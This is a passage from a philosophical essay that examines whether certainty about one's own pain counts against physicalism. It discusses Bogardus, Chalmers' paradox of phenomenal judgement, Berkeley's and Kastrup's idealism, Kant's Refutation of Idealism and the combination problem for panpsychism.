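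The restricted thesis also helps the physicalist. Being a firing of C-fibres involves nerve cells and electric charges, which the woman does not grasp by feeling her tooth ache. A physicalist can say that this is why she doesn't learn that her pain is physical. Goff could answer that her pain would consist of the cells and charges, not merely combine with them. But he already allows that she may be unable to introspect the simpler experiences that make up her pain, so he has to explain why nerve cells could not be hidden from her in the same way.

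## Could a physical mind be certain of its experience, and would a non-physical one do better?

The argument from revelation depends on the woman learning from her toothache what pain is. An older argument against physicalism depends only on her being unable to be wrong about whether she is in pain. Kurt Baier made it in *Smart on sensations* (1962; central passage quoted in Rorty 1965), which criticises J. J. C. Smart's theory that sensations are brain processes. Baier imagined physiologists with an instrument so good that its readings always agreed with honest reports of experience. If a reading contradicted what a man said about his pain, they could infer that he was lying but not that he was mistaken, because Baier thought a mistake about being in pain "inconceivable". On this view, the man has more authority about his pain than even the best physiology could have. Nobody has that authority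 about brain processes, which anyone can inspect, so Baier concluded that pains are not brain processes.

Smart agreed with part of this. He said that if he felt a pain, no gadget attached to his skull could make him take back his report of it. But if the gadget found nothing in common between his brain states at different times when he was in pain, he said he would give up his theory and perhaps become a dualist.

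Rorty considers a harder case for Baier, in which physiologists have found the same brain process in everyone who reports pain, and doctors relieve pain only by acting directly on the brain. Jones thinks he has no pain, but an instrument he is watching registers the pain process. Rorty thinks Jones would begin to suspect that he does not use the word "pain" as other people do. But nobody could tell whether Jones had misnamed a feeling or misjudged it. His infallibility would then mean only that he is right if he is sincere and knows what pain is, and other people could always deny that he knows what it is. They might even teach children the word with a machine that murmurs "pain" whenever the right brain process occurs, and tell any adult who disagreed with the machine that the training had failed.

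Rorty is probably right about how other people would treat Jones, but he explains less well why Jones should give in. Jones can ignore the word and ask himself whether anything feels bad. If nothing seems to, correcting his use of the word is unlikely to persuade him that he is suffering.

### An argument that people have no parts

Bogardus (2011), in *What certainty teaches*, takes up the question of what Jones could reasonably believe about himself. He notes that Baier's conclusion no longer troubles physicalists, because hardly any philosophers now think introspection is infallible. Most still think it cannot go wildly wrong, so that nobody could be in severe pain while it seemed to them that they were not. Bogardus argues that physicalists are not entitled to this view.

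His target is what he calls the Complex View, on which a person has parts, such as the parts of a brain, and her mental life is the interaction of those parts or results from it. In slightly simplified form, he argues:

1. If the Complex View is true, I cannot rule out with certainty that introspection is a chain of causes and effects that takes time.
2. If introspection is such a chain, I could gain good evidence that I am in fierce pain right now.
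3. If I cannot be certain that one claim is false, and it entails a second claim, I cannot be certain that the second is false.
4. So if the Complex View is true, I cannot be certain that I could not gain good evidence that I am in fierce pain right now.

Bogardus is not in pain as he writes, and he thinks he can be certain that no such evidence is possible. He concludes that the Complex View is false and that he is a simple thing, one without parts.

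The philosopher Michael Tye suggested a model of introspection that shows how it could go wrong. Suppose the mind has a consciousness box and a belief box. When someone has an experience, a sentence describing it appears in the consciousness box. A mechanism then copies the sentence into the belief box, adding "I am aware that" at the start. A skilled enough surgeon could alter the mechanism so that when the consciousness box contained "there is fierce pain", the mechanism wrote in the belief box that there is no fierce pain. The patient would then be in fierce pain but sincerely believe that nothing hurt.

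Suppose the woman with the toothache is comfortable today and reading a magazine. She learns, on excellent evidence, that she has such a mechanism and that a surgeon has interfered with it in this way. Bogardus says that if she accepts the model, it would be reasonable for her to believe she is in agony. The same could happen on any theory in which an experience produces a belief about itself through a chain of causes, whether through an inner scanner or a thought that the experience triggers.

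### Testing the premises

The third premise needs a restriction, though it looks like plain logic. If pain is C-fibre firing and could not have been anything else, "my C-fibres are firing" entails "I am in pain". Nobody can be certain without a scan that her C-fibres are idle, so the unrestricted premise would then imply that nobody can be certain without a scan that she is not in pain. No physicalist has to accept a rule that settles the question so quickly. Bogardus in effect limits the premise to entailments that people can be certain of by reflection, as they can be certain that no prime minister is a prime number. The premise is then hard to deny, but reflection alone has to establish the second premise too.

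Bogardus supports the second premise by comparing introspection with sight. Any causal process can go badly wrong, and for any visual experience a person could get evidence that her surroundings are nothing like what she seems to see. A physicalist could answer as Smart did. The evidence that the woman is in agony depends on a theory about which contents of the consciousness box are pains, and scientists must have based that theory on what people said about their pains. If she feels fine, perhaps she should conclude that the theory is wrong about her. But the theory has held for everyone else, and if it is true, she would believe she felt fine whether or not she was in agony. Her report is therefore weak evidence against it, as Rorty said of Jones's.

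*Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself?* (Goldstick, 2023) describes a report by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher on American soldiers wounded at Anzio in the Second World War. A very high percentage of them said their extensive wounds did not hurt, or hurt too little for them to want medication. They were clear-headed and not in shock, and many had received no narcotics, yet they complained as loudly as anyone about a badly inserted needle. Some pain researchers held that the wounds caused a sensation of pain and that relief at being alive blocked only the reaction to it. In 1968 Ronald Melzack and K. L. Casey replied that a pain that isn't painful is a paradox, and that it is simpler to say the soldiers felt none. Their argument is the stronger one. Still, the researchers they criticised were offering a soldier evidence that he was in pain when he thought he was not, and it is hard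 to maintain that stronger evidence of this kind is impossible.

The first premise is the most secure. If the woman is a brain, or something a brain produces, she can't tell by reflection alone how the brain keeps track of its own states.

Even if all three premises are true, it follows only that a person with parts cannot be certain that evidence against her belief is impossible. She could still be certain that she is free of pain. Chalmers drew a similar distinction in reply to Tim Bayne, who had objected that people are certain of their experiences only under favourable conditions, such as paying attention, and cannot be certain that those conditions hold. Chalmers replied that this shows at most that they cannot be certain that they are certain. If introspection is not in fact a fallible chain of causes, the woman might be certain that nothing hurts without being certain that she is certain.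 Bogardus finds it incredible that he should lack this higher-level certainty. But most people are convinced that they are not in agony, and few have any opinion about what evidence is possible.

### Giving up the certainty

A physicalist can also accept the whole argument except the last step. On this view, the woman with the magazine has overwhelming reason to believe that she is not in fierce pain, but a bizarre enough set of scans could give her reason to doubt it. Armstrong, who thought introspection was the brain scanning itself, accepted that the scan could be wrong.

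Bogardus thinks this is a lot to give up. He says he is far more confident that his belief is immune to evidence than that he is a brain. The argument leaves a choice between the two claims, so anyone who shares his confidence should agree with him. But there is a great deal of evidence that mental life depends on the brain, including the effects of injuries, anaesthetics and alcohol. Bogardus's opposing conviction is that no possible evidence, even from sciences that do not yet exist, could undermine his belief. A physicalist can reasonably think that this conviction is weaker than the evidence about the brain, and that she gives up very little by rejecting it, since she can know that she is comfortable without her belief being immune to all possible evidence.

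### The pain that is not there

A physicalist can keep the certainty by denying that pain causes the belief that one is in pain. If a belief can contain the experience it is about, as Chalmers and Balog think, no surgeon could remove the pain and leave the belief in place. Forming the belief may take time and involve causes, but the pain is present whenever the belief is complete.

Bogardus objects that even a belief that cannot be false may not be certain, for much the same reason as with the coin-tosser's prime number. His best objection is that the reply does not apply to the belief he chose, that he is *not* in fierce pain, because a belief cannot contain a pain that does not exist. He says he picked a negative belief to avoid this reply. The philosopher John Pollock had noticed the difficulty in 1986, and Chalmers accepts it, since the beliefs he counts as infallible all concern a quality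 that is present.

The woman could try to reach the negative belief indirectly. She could attend to everything she feels as she reads the magazine and think "it is like this", a belief that contains her comfort, the weight of the magazine and the taste of her tea. To conclude that none of it is fierce pain, she has to compare what she feels with a concept of pain that she formed long ago, and she has to be sure that her attention left nothing out. The surgeon could interfere with either step.

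Goldstick points out that we could instead define "pain" as being in a certain state and knowing it, so that nobody could be in pain without knowing it. This threatens a regress, since a person in pain would seem to need to know that she knew it, and so on. Goldstick answers that one underlying state can give a person any number of dispositions. Someone reading a sentence, for example, is aware that she is reading, aware of that awareness, and so on, without having infinitely many thoughts. The definition rules out a false belief that one is not in pain, but someone could still falsely believe that she is.

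We could also define "pain" as either being in the state or having the immediate impression of being in it. Anyone who had the impression would then be in pain by definition. But a person could be in the state without the impression and wrongly believe that she was not in pain. Each of these definitions rules out error in only one of the two beliefs, that one is in pain or that one is not.

Goldstick tries to protect both. He thinks a sensation counts as pain only if the person wants it to stop, and that to want something is to be disposed to act so as to get it. Someone who believes she wants relief is disposed to seek it, even if she has poor grounds for the belief. So her belief that she wants relief can itself be a desire for relief, and an immediate sense of being in pain can amount to being in pain. He claims this only for some ordinary senses of the word "pain". The proposal is ingenious,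 but it accounts for the wanting better than the feeling. Someone who mistakenly thought she wanted relief might go and find a painkiller although nothing hurt, and many people would say she was not in pain.

Bogardus has an answer to every attempt to make awareness of a pain part of the pain itself. Even if nobody can be in fierce pain without believing that she is, the woman can use this principle to rule out such pain with certainty only if she is certain that she has no such belief. She learns what she believes by introspection too, so if the surgeon can tamper with her access to her pains, he can also tamper with her access to her beliefs. Bogardus adds that small children can be certain that they are not in agony, though they have never heard of the principle and could not reason from it.

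So a physicalist can defend the certainty of a few beliefs about a pain that is present, but not of the belief that there is no pain. This would favor dualism if dualists could do better.

### Is a simple soul safer?

Bogardus considers the objection that his argument works equally well against his own view, since perhaps a simple thing also cannot be certain that introspection is not a causal process. He replies that the Complex View has more content than the Simple View. The Complex View includes a picture of interacting parts, and in some possible situations that fit the picture, introspection is plainly a chain of causes. The Simple View is only the claim that a person has no parts. Someone who holds it can start from her certainty that she is not in fierce pain and infer that introspection is not a fallible process, and nothing in the view conflicts with this conclusion.

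This makes the Simple View compatible with certainty but does not explain the certainty. In a soul without parts, one thought can presumably still cause another, as happens when Descartes reasons. If a pain in such a soul caused a belief, the demon could take the surgeon's place and block the belief. Bogardus replaces the surgeon with a demon when he considers versions of the Complex View on which people are immaterial. He rules this out for simple souls only by assuming the certainty he wants to protect.

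The conclusion that a person has no parts also doesn't establish dualism, because such a person might be a physical particle. Bogardus notes that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm once took seriously the idea that people are material things without parts. Most present-day dualists claim only that experiences are something over and above the physical, which is compatible with a person's brain producing her judgements.

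### The zombie's book

Physicists have found no sign that anything non-physical moves matter. If every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, events in the woman's nervous system are enough to explain why she winces, reaches for a painkiller and says "it hurts". If her ache is not physical, it seems to play no part in causing any of this. The view that the brain produces experiences but they have no physical effects is called epiphenomenalism. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers says that his dualism implies at least a weak form of epiphenomenalism, but he does not quite adopt the view because he thinks nobody understands causation well enough to settle the matter.

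Most people find epiphenomenalism hard to believe, though Chalmers thinks it causes few problems in explaining ordinary behavior. Someone can explain why he reaches for a book by describing how his brain registers it, without mentioning what the book looks like to him. It is harder to accept that experience plays no part in explaining why people talk about experience.

Chalmers makes the point with his own zombie twin. The twin spends long hours at a computer writing about the mysteries of consciousness. He says he loves deep greens and purples, and he argues that zombie materialists are leaving something out. He even pities his own zombie twin, who worries about consciousness without having any. All of this has a physical explanation, because the zombie's world contains nothing non-physical. The same processes go on in Chalmers's brain, so the same explanation covers the book he wrote.

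He calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgement. By a judgement, he means what is left of a belief once we subtract any experience that belongs to it, roughly a disposition to say certain things and act accordingly. The paradox comes from four claims:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. The physical facts fix what judgements people make about their experience.
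3. The physical facts do not logically guarantee that there is any experience.
4. People know that they have experiences.

The first two claims imply that everyone's judgements about experience have a physical explanation. The third implies that this explanation would be just as good if nobody had any experience, which makes it hard to see how the fourth could be true. The debunking argument for illusionism draws on the same facts, and Chalmers calls it the most powerful argument for that view.

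The problem is especially awkward for a dualist who argues from certainty. She rejected physicalism because a physical process seemed too fragile to make her certain of her pain. She now has to say that her judgement that she is in pain comes entirely from a physical process, and that the pain contributed nothing to it.

### Knowledge without effects

Sydney Shoemaker turned this difficulty into two arguments in 1975. In the version Chalmers discusses, the first argument is that a belief is knowledge only if the thing it is about helped to cause it, and an epiphenomenal pain cannot cause a belief. The second compares the woman with her zombie twin. The twin has the same beliefs, but the twin's are false and unjustified. The woman formed her beliefs in the same way, so they are unjustified too.

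In 1996, Chalmers answered that causes can't explain what justifies the woman's belief about her ache, because any cause might have failed to operate. If her belief depended only on a causal link to the ache, or on a mechanism that usually gets things right, there would be a sceptical scenario in which the link or mechanism failed but everything seemed the same to her. But no scenario without experience seems the same to her, because her experience is part of how things seem. The ache itself therefore justifies her belief, and she is acquainted with it simply by having it. The zombie has no ache and so lacks this justification. *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* also appeals to acquaintance to solve the paradox.

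Critics reply that the woman would have made the same judgement without the ache, and that the zombie also claims to be acquainted with its experience. Chalmers answers that neither point matters, because the woman has evidence that the zombie lacks, even if she would have made the same judgement without it.

This overlooks the difference between having evidence for a belief and holding the belief because of that evidence. Suppose a juror hears conclusive evidence against a defendant but convicts him because she dislikes his face. She is right that he is guilty, and she has excellent evidence, but she doesn't know it, because the evidence is not why she believes it. Smithies would call this a basing error. If aches have no effects, the woman seems to be in a similar position. Her ache supports her belief, but her neurons would have produced the belief without it.

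Chalmers later called his 1996 discussion "at best suboptimal" and gave a better answer: the ache is part of the belief, so it does not need to cause the belief. This also deals with the argument about zombies. The zombie has the same brain as the woman and says the same words, but its concept lacks the experience that hers contains. Its thought is probably about nothing, so it is not the same belief formed in the same way.

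This answer is only as good as the theory of concepts behind it, and its limits are the same for dualists and physicalists. On either theory, the woman's belief that she is *not* in fierce pain contains no pain. Her zombie twin would be right to deny being in pain. Chalmers suggested in 1996, as Schwarz later did with the ski slope example, that people can automatically rule out having a vastly different experience. That is plausible, but it is equally plausible if the woman's present experience is a state of her brain, as physicalists think.

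The dualist also has to explain what happens after the belief forms. The woman's words to the dentist come from her brain, so on the epiphenomenalist view the ache is part of her belief but does not influence what she says. Her memory of the ache next week will also come from brain changes that the ache did not cause. Chalmers thinks it is enough if her earlier belief about the ache, which was knowledge at the time, is causally connected to her later one. If someone insists that real memory requires the ache to have left a trace, he is willing to call hers "pseudo-memory" and thinks nothing important is lost. Many people would disagree, since they suppose they remember a bad toothache because of how much it hurt.

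Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, defends epiphenomenalism more boldly. She thinks the paradox arises only for dualists who treat experiences as non-physical but still understand the person who has them, and her judgements, in physicalist terms. If experience is also central to what a person is and to what judging is, then a matching brain process is not enough for a matching judgement. This removes the contradiction among the four claims by denying the second. But the woman would have said she was in pain even if she had felt none, so one can still wonder why her words agree with what she knows.

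### Letting the pain do something

A dualist can avoid all this by rejecting the first claim and holding that experiences act on the brain. Descartes held this view, which is called interactionism. If it is right, the woman can say "it hurts" because it hurts. In 1989 the physicist Avshalom Elitzur argued for interactionism from the fact that people talk about consciousness. He concluded that the laws of physics must be incomplete, and suggested that the second law of thermodynamics might be false.

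Chalmers thought in 1996 that interactionism was a bad bet on the future of physics and would not help in any case. If physicists did find a non-physical influence at work in the brain, they would describe it by what it does. We could then conceive of a zombie that had this influence but no experience, and that still wrote books about consciousness. By 2003 he was more sympathetic, and counted interactionism among the three serious options for someone who accepts that experience exists and rejects physicalism and idealism. The others were epiphenomenalism and the view that experience, or something like it, belongs to the inner nature of matter, and so has effects whenever matter does. *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism* objects that even on this last view, a person's own conscious states, as states of her mind, would make no difference to the world.

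Interactionism is probably the most natural form of dualism, and it gives a straightforward account of how the woman knows about her toothache. But if her ache produces her belief, the belief is at the end of a chain of causes, which a demon could break between the soul and the brain, or between one state of the soul and the next, as easily as the surgeon could between two boxes. An interactionist can protect the belief from the demon by saying that it also contains the ache, but a physicalist can say the same.

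## Does the certainty show that reality is mental?

Dualists have trouble explaining how an ache that is not physical could move a physical hand. Idealists avoid the problem by saying that the hand is mental too. They often argue for this from the certainty people have about experience. If a woman can be sure that she feels something but not that she has a tooth, an idealist asks why she should believe in anything of a different kind from what she feels. The argument goes roughly like this:

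1. People know with certainty that there are experiences.
2. If people know about matter at all, they infer it from their experiences.
3. They do not need this inference, because minds and experiences can explain everything that matter is supposed to explain.
4. Nobody should believe in an extra kind of thing that explains nothing.
5. So there are only minds and experiences.

Illusionists deny that there are experiences of the kind the argument begins with. Schwitzgebel, who thinks people know the things around them better than their own experience, would question the claim about inference. Even for someone who accepts the whole argument, it doesn't make the conclusion certain, because the claim that minds can explain everything is far from certain.

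### Teeth and animals

Experience need not come first in reality just because it comes first in what people know. People often discover an effect before its cause, so the order in which they learn about things is a poor guide to which depends on which. In the early 1820s, the English doctor Gideon Mantell studied some large fossil teeth and concluded that they came from a giant plant-eating reptile, which he named Iguanodon. He knew about the teeth first and was surer of them, but the animal existed first and grew the teeth. Similarly, if brains produce experiences, people could still know their experiences long before they know anything about brains.

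An idealist can reply that Mantell inferred more of the same kind of thing, since teeth and reptiles are both animal bodies, whereas someone who infers matter from experience adds a new kind of thing. Kastrup (2017), in *On the Plausibility of Idealism*, similarly compares the idealist to someone who infers that the Earth continues beyond the horizon, and the physicalist to someone who infers a second, "shadow" Earth. The argument is that idealism posits fewer kinds of things, and it doesn't depend on what people know first.

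Idealists object that their opponents add a second kind of thing to experience. This objection works well against dualists, who believe in two kinds of thing. But physicalists believe in only one kind, and think that experiences belong to it. To show that physicalists have added anything, an idealist must first show that experience is not physical, and being certain that a tooth hurts does not show that.

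Kastrup thinks people know experience in a way that sets it apart from everything in physics. In *No ghost, just a shell*, he points out that physicists could replace the force of gravity with the curvature of spacetime because nobody had direct acquaintance with either, whereas nobody can get rid of a pain by redefining it. That is true, but physicists still accepted that apples fall and changed only the theory of why they do. A physicalist can likewise leave the pain as it is and offer a theory of what it is.

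### Berkeley's case against matter

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley gave the best-known argument for idealism in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710). He starts by claiming that the objects of human knowledge are ideas, by which he means sensations, feelings, and whatever people remember or imagine. An apple is a colour, a taste, a smell, a shape and a texture that people have found together and given one name. Ideas exist only when a mind perceives them, so the apple, being a collection of ideas, does too.

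The argument depends on the claim that people perceive only their own ideas, and certainty does not support that claim. A detective may be surer of what a letter about a burglary says than of whether it is true, but the letter is still about the burglary, not itself. Similarly, someone may be surer of how an apple looks than of the apple itself, and still be seeing the apple.

Berkeley rejects the suggestion that ideas are copies of things outside the mind, because "an idea can be like nothing but an idea". He argues that if we can perceive the originals, they are already ideas, and if we can't, it makes no sense to say that a colour is like something invisible. This is persuasive about pain, since it is hard to see how anything but a feeling could be like the way a pain feels. It is less persuasive about arrangement. A written score resembles a melody in the order and spacing of its notes,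 even though the score makes no sound. Matter might resemble people's experience of it in the same way.

Berkeley would reply that shape and number are ideas too. He thinks nobody can conceive of something extended and moving without also giving it a colour or some other quality that people can sense. He also observes that an object's apparent size and shape change with the position of the eye, but he concedes that this shows only that people do not learn the true size through their senses.

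Berkeley's other argument, which does not rely on likeness, is that even if matter is possible, people cannot know that it exists. Through the senses they know only their sensations, which they can have in dreams when no corresponding bodies are present. They would have to infer matter from something it explains, but those who believe in matter admit that they don't understand how a body could produce an idea in a mind. Berkeley imagines an intelligence with all the reader's ideas, in the same order, but with no bodies causing them. It would have exactly the same reasons as the reader to believe in bodies.

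Descartes used such a case to test what he knew, while Berkeley used it to suggest that matter isn't needed to explain experience. The case does show that nobody can have the certainty about bodies that Descartes's demon test requires. But an inference can be reasonable without being certain. Mantell reasonably inferred an extinct reptile from fossil teeth, even though the teeth might have been forgeries. People can also have good reason to believe in a cause without knowing how it works, as they did with willow bark, which they used to relieve pain long before anyone knew the chemistry.

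Berkeley said he would give up his whole case if readers could so much as conceive of a tree that existed outside every mind. He thought they would fail, because anyone who imagines an unperceived tree is thinking of it. But the person who imagines a scene doesn't have to be part of it. A woman can imagine a world in which she was never born, although she has to be alive to imagine it.

Ramm (2021), in *Panpsychism and the First-Person Perspective*, offers a more modest version. Things always appear in his field of consciousness, and he counts this as some evidence for idealism. But things would appear there whenever he checked even if most of them existed unperceived, just as a fridge light is on whenever someone opens the door even if it is off the rest of the time. So the fact that things always appear in his consciousness is not evidence for idealism.

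### Other people and empty rooms

The idealist's premises seem to count against other minds as well as matter. The woman with the toothache has never felt her dentist's experiences. She infers them from what he says and does, which the demon could imitate. If she should not believe in matter because she can do without it, perhaps she should not believe in the dentist's mind either. She would then be a solipsist, someone who believes that only her own mind exists. Most idealists want to keep believing in other people and in the furniture in empty rooms. So they must allow some inferences beyond a person's own experience, and explain why the inference to matter is worse.

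Berkeley reasons that when he opens his eyes in daylight, he can't choose what he sees, so something other than his own will must cause it. He has already ruled out matter, and he thinks ideas are passive and can't cause anything, so he concludes that the cause is another mind. The order and steadiness of what he sees suggest to him that this mind is wise and benevolent. For him, the laws of nature are the rules by which it gives people their sensations. The table in his empty study exists because he would perceive it if he went in, or because some other mind perceives it now.

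Berkeley's inference to God looks rather like the inference to matter that he rejected. He infers God from God's effects, and he admits that people have, strictly speaking, no idea of a mind, though they understand words such as "willing" and "loving". He replies that people know from their own case what it is for a mind to produce ideas, because they can picture things at will. That gives him some advantage over those who believe in matter, though picturing a tree is very different from what God is supposed to do in keeping a universe in order.

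Kastrup concedes that every theory except solipsism needs at least one inference beyond direct experience. He infers that consciousness extends beyond individual people. In his view, there is a single universal consciousness, and each living thing is a part of it that has lost touch with the rest. He models this on dissociative identity disorder, a psychiatric condition in which one person seems to have several centres of awareness, called alters. In *The Universe in Consciousness* (2018), he cites a German patient some of whose alters said they were blind. When one of these alters was in control, doctors did not find the brain activity that normally goes with sight, even though her eyes were open.

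On this view, the thoughts of the universal consciousness surround each living thing, which experiences their effects on it as a physical world. The world does not look like thoughts because evolution shaped perception for survival, just as an icon on a computer screen looks nothing like the file it stands for. The woman and her dentist see the same room because the same thoughts surround them both. Her brain is how her inner life looks to him. The universe existed before there were living things because those thoughts were already occurring, so fossils do not count against this kind of idealism.

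The theory avoids solipsism, but most of the experiences it posits are no more certain than the existence of atoms. Kastrup holds that even the workings of the woman's liver may correspond to experiences that she cannot report, and that people may have experiences under general anaesthetic that they forget. If she believes in these experiences, she has to infer them. The known cases of dissociation have occurred in people with brains, so they are weak evidence that a mind could divide without one. Kastrup would say that a brain is only how a mind looks from outside, but that is part of the theory the cases are supposed to support. He says the laws of nature are built into the universal consciousness, much as physicalists say they are built into the physical world, and neither side has an advantage on this point.

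Helen Yetter-Chappell, who has defended epiphenomenalism, also develops a version of idealism in *Idealism Without God*. She starts with Berkeley's God and takes away his beliefs, desires and intentions, leaving only sensory experiences, which she calls a tapestry. The tapestry includes how each thing is experienced from every position and by every kind of perceiver, including bats and insects, and the laws of physics govern how it changes. She holds that when someone sees a blue cup, the part of the tapestry that is the cup's blueness from where they are sitting literally becomes part of their mind. On this view, people can be as directly aware of the blue of the sky as of a pain in the thigh.

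Even if cups consist of experiences, that would not make people certain of cups as they are of pains. Yetter-Chappell says that a hallucination can have the same phenomenal character as a perception, and differs only in not connecting the person with the tapestry. So the demon could still make a person experience blueness when there is no cup, and the person could be certain of the blueness without being certain of the cup.

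Yetter-Chappell admits that the world she describes is much more complicated than the materialist's. When lightning strikes a tree, the tapestry has to change from every point of view at once, and she does not want this to be a brute miracle. She suggests that experiences in the tapestry are so tightly bound together that changing one changes the others. For instance, when someone sees a line divide a blue circle in half, the line divides the blueness too. But the circle and its colour belong to a single view, and it is unclear why views from opposite sides of a tree should be bound as tightly, whereas a materialist can explain the connection by saying that they are views of one tree.

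Yetter-Chappell calls her solutions speculative. She has since developed the theory in a book, *The View from Everywhere* (2025). According to the blog post *Helen interviewed on Idealism* (2021), however, she gave idealism only about a 30 per cent chance of being true.

### Kant's Refutation of Idealism

Kant attacked the assumption that people first know their own experiences and then work out what lies beyond them. In the Refutation of Idealism, a short passage he added to the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* in 1787, he argued that people could not know even their own experiences, as events in time, without perceiving things outside themselves. Chignell, in *Causal Refutations of Idealism*, reconstructs the argument, which in simplified form is:

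1. I am aware that my experiences happened in a certain order.
2. I can be aware of this only if there is something lasting by which I can tell their order.
3. None of my own conscious states can be this lasting thing.
4. Time itself cannot be it either.
5. So I perceive lasting things in space outside me.

Suppose a woman remembers a phone call and the start of her toothache, but neither memory includes a date. To tell which came first, she may recall the time on the kitchen clock, or that it was still dark outside when the phone rang. She can't use another of her experiences instead, because she would have to work out when that one happened too. She can't use time itself either, because nobody can look at time and see when something happened. Kant claims that without anything like the clock or the sky, she could not put her past in order at all.

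Chignell examines a popular reading on which a person must know that successive states of outside things caused some of her experiences, and he finds several difficulties with it. Some memories do reveal their order, as when someone remembers thinking about the first half of a match while watching the second. People could also have had an inner clock, such as a voice that had counted every second since their birth, so the claim that memories do not reveal their order is true only of human beings as they happen to be.

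The Refutation also starts from something a sceptic can doubt. The woman might have come into existence five minutes ago with false memories, a possibility Bertrand Russell raised about everyone. She may be certain of what she feels now, but not of the order of what she felt before. Georges Dicker, who defends the argument, therefore restates its first premise to say only that people seem able to put their experiences in order. Chignell thinks this change is fatal. It at least makes the conclusion harder to reach, because if she only seems to know the order of her experiences, a clock she only seems to see might be enough to explain that.

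Kim (2024), in *The Meaning of 'Refutation' in Kant's Refutation of Idealism*, reports a consensus that Kant's argument has serious gaps if he meant it to prove the sceptic wrong. Kim thinks Kant had a different aim. In a legal essay, Kant used "refutation" to mean showing that a tempting claim rests on a hidden confusion. His example was a man who thinks he may reprint and sell a book because he has bought a copy, when owning the copy does not give him any right to the text. Someone who sees the confusion should stop making the claim, even if nobody has proved the opposite. Read this way, the Refutation gives idealists reason to doubt that people must infer everything beyond their own experience, but it does not prove that there is an outside world.

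Even if Kant's Refutation of Idealism succeeds, it does not refute Kastrup or Yetter-Chappell. They believe that lasting things exist outside any individual person's mind and that these things are also mental, and Kant's argument does not settle whether they are. The argument challenges solipsism and the position of Descartes early in the *Meditations*, where he is sure of his thoughts and unsure of everything else. Kant himself held that people know objects in space only as they appear, and scholars disagree about whether the Refutation depends on that doctrine.

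### What matter is in itself

Panpsychists do not have to deny that there is matter. Russell and the astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested in the 1920s that experience might be what matter is in itself. Physicists describe an electron by its mass, charge and spin, and they explain each of these by how things behave. To say that an electron has a negative charge, for example, is to say how it acts around other charged things. The description resembles a job advertisement, which lists the duties but does not say who will do them. In outline, the argument is:

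1. Physics describes only what matter does.
2. Matter must also be something in itself, apart from what it does.
3. By having an experience, a person knows what that experience is in itself.
4. Her experience is a state of her brain, which is matter.
5. So at least some matter is, in itself, experience.
6. The simplest hypothesis is that the rest of matter is too.

Galen Strawson argued in 2006 that at least some of the basic constituents of the physical world must involve experience. If none did, experience would have to arise from things entirely without it, which is the difficulty panpsychists find in ordinary physicalism.

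The premise that a person knows what her experience is in itself requires revelation. If she can only recognise an ache, then however certain she is that it hurts, she knows no more about what it is in itself than a physicist knows about an electron. Goff, who defends revelation, thinks its benefit is that people know what at least one part of reality is in itself.

Even if revelation is true, the argument still has to get from brains to everything else. Brains are a small and unusual sample of matter, so it would be rash to conclude from them alone that all matter is mental. Goff's own proposal makes this step harder, because he says that pain+, the larger property, has aspects that are not experiences. If matter can have aspects of that kind, all of an electron's aspects might be non-experiential.

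A panpsychist can answer that nobody has any idea what else matter could be in itself. Yetter-Chappell argues similarly for idealism, saying that experience is the only inner nature people can make sense of, but she grants that there could be others. People's inability to imagine another nature doesn't make it less likely to exist.

### Adding up small experiences

Even if every particle in the woman's jaw and brain has some tiny experience, it is not obvious how these would make up one toothache that one person feels. William James raised this difficulty in *The Principles of Psychology* by imagining twelve men who are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely the men stand together and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence. Philosophers now call this difficulty the combination problem.

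The philosopher Sam Coleman gives a sharper version of the problem, which Kastrup regards as perhaps the best argument against panpsychism. When hydrogen and oxygen atoms form a water molecule, they change but go on existing inside it. If minds combine in the same way, the small minds must go on existing inside the large one. Suppose one of them sees only blue and another sees only red, and together they form a mind that sees purple. The large mind can't include the point of view of seeing only blue, since it sees something else. If the small minds instead disappear when the large one forms, they contribute nothing to it as points of view, and a new mind has appeared without explanation, which is what panpsychists rejected ordinary physicalism to avoid.

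A panpsychist might say that the small experiences do survive, but blend so thoroughly that the woman cannot find them by introspection. This reply weakens the panpsychist's own argument, which needs the premise that feeling an ache reveals what the ache is. According to the reply, the ache consists of countless tiny experiences that the feeling does not reveal. Goff, who accepts hidden components of this sort, can still hold that the feeling reveals something. But the less the feeling reveals, the less reason there is to think that anyone knows what matter is in itself, even in their own brain.

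Kastrup thinks that panpsychists go wrong by assuming that minds have the same parts as bodies. Physicists found particles by dividing up the things people perceive. The image of a person on a television screen consists of pixels, but nobody infers that the person in the studio does. He recommends starting with one universal mind, as do cosmopsychists, who hold that the universe as a whole is conscious. They have to explain how one mind could contain many that can't read each other's thoughts, and Kastrup appeals to dissociation to explain this. The woman can't test either theory by attending to her toothache, in which she finds no tiny experiences and no sign of a larger mind.
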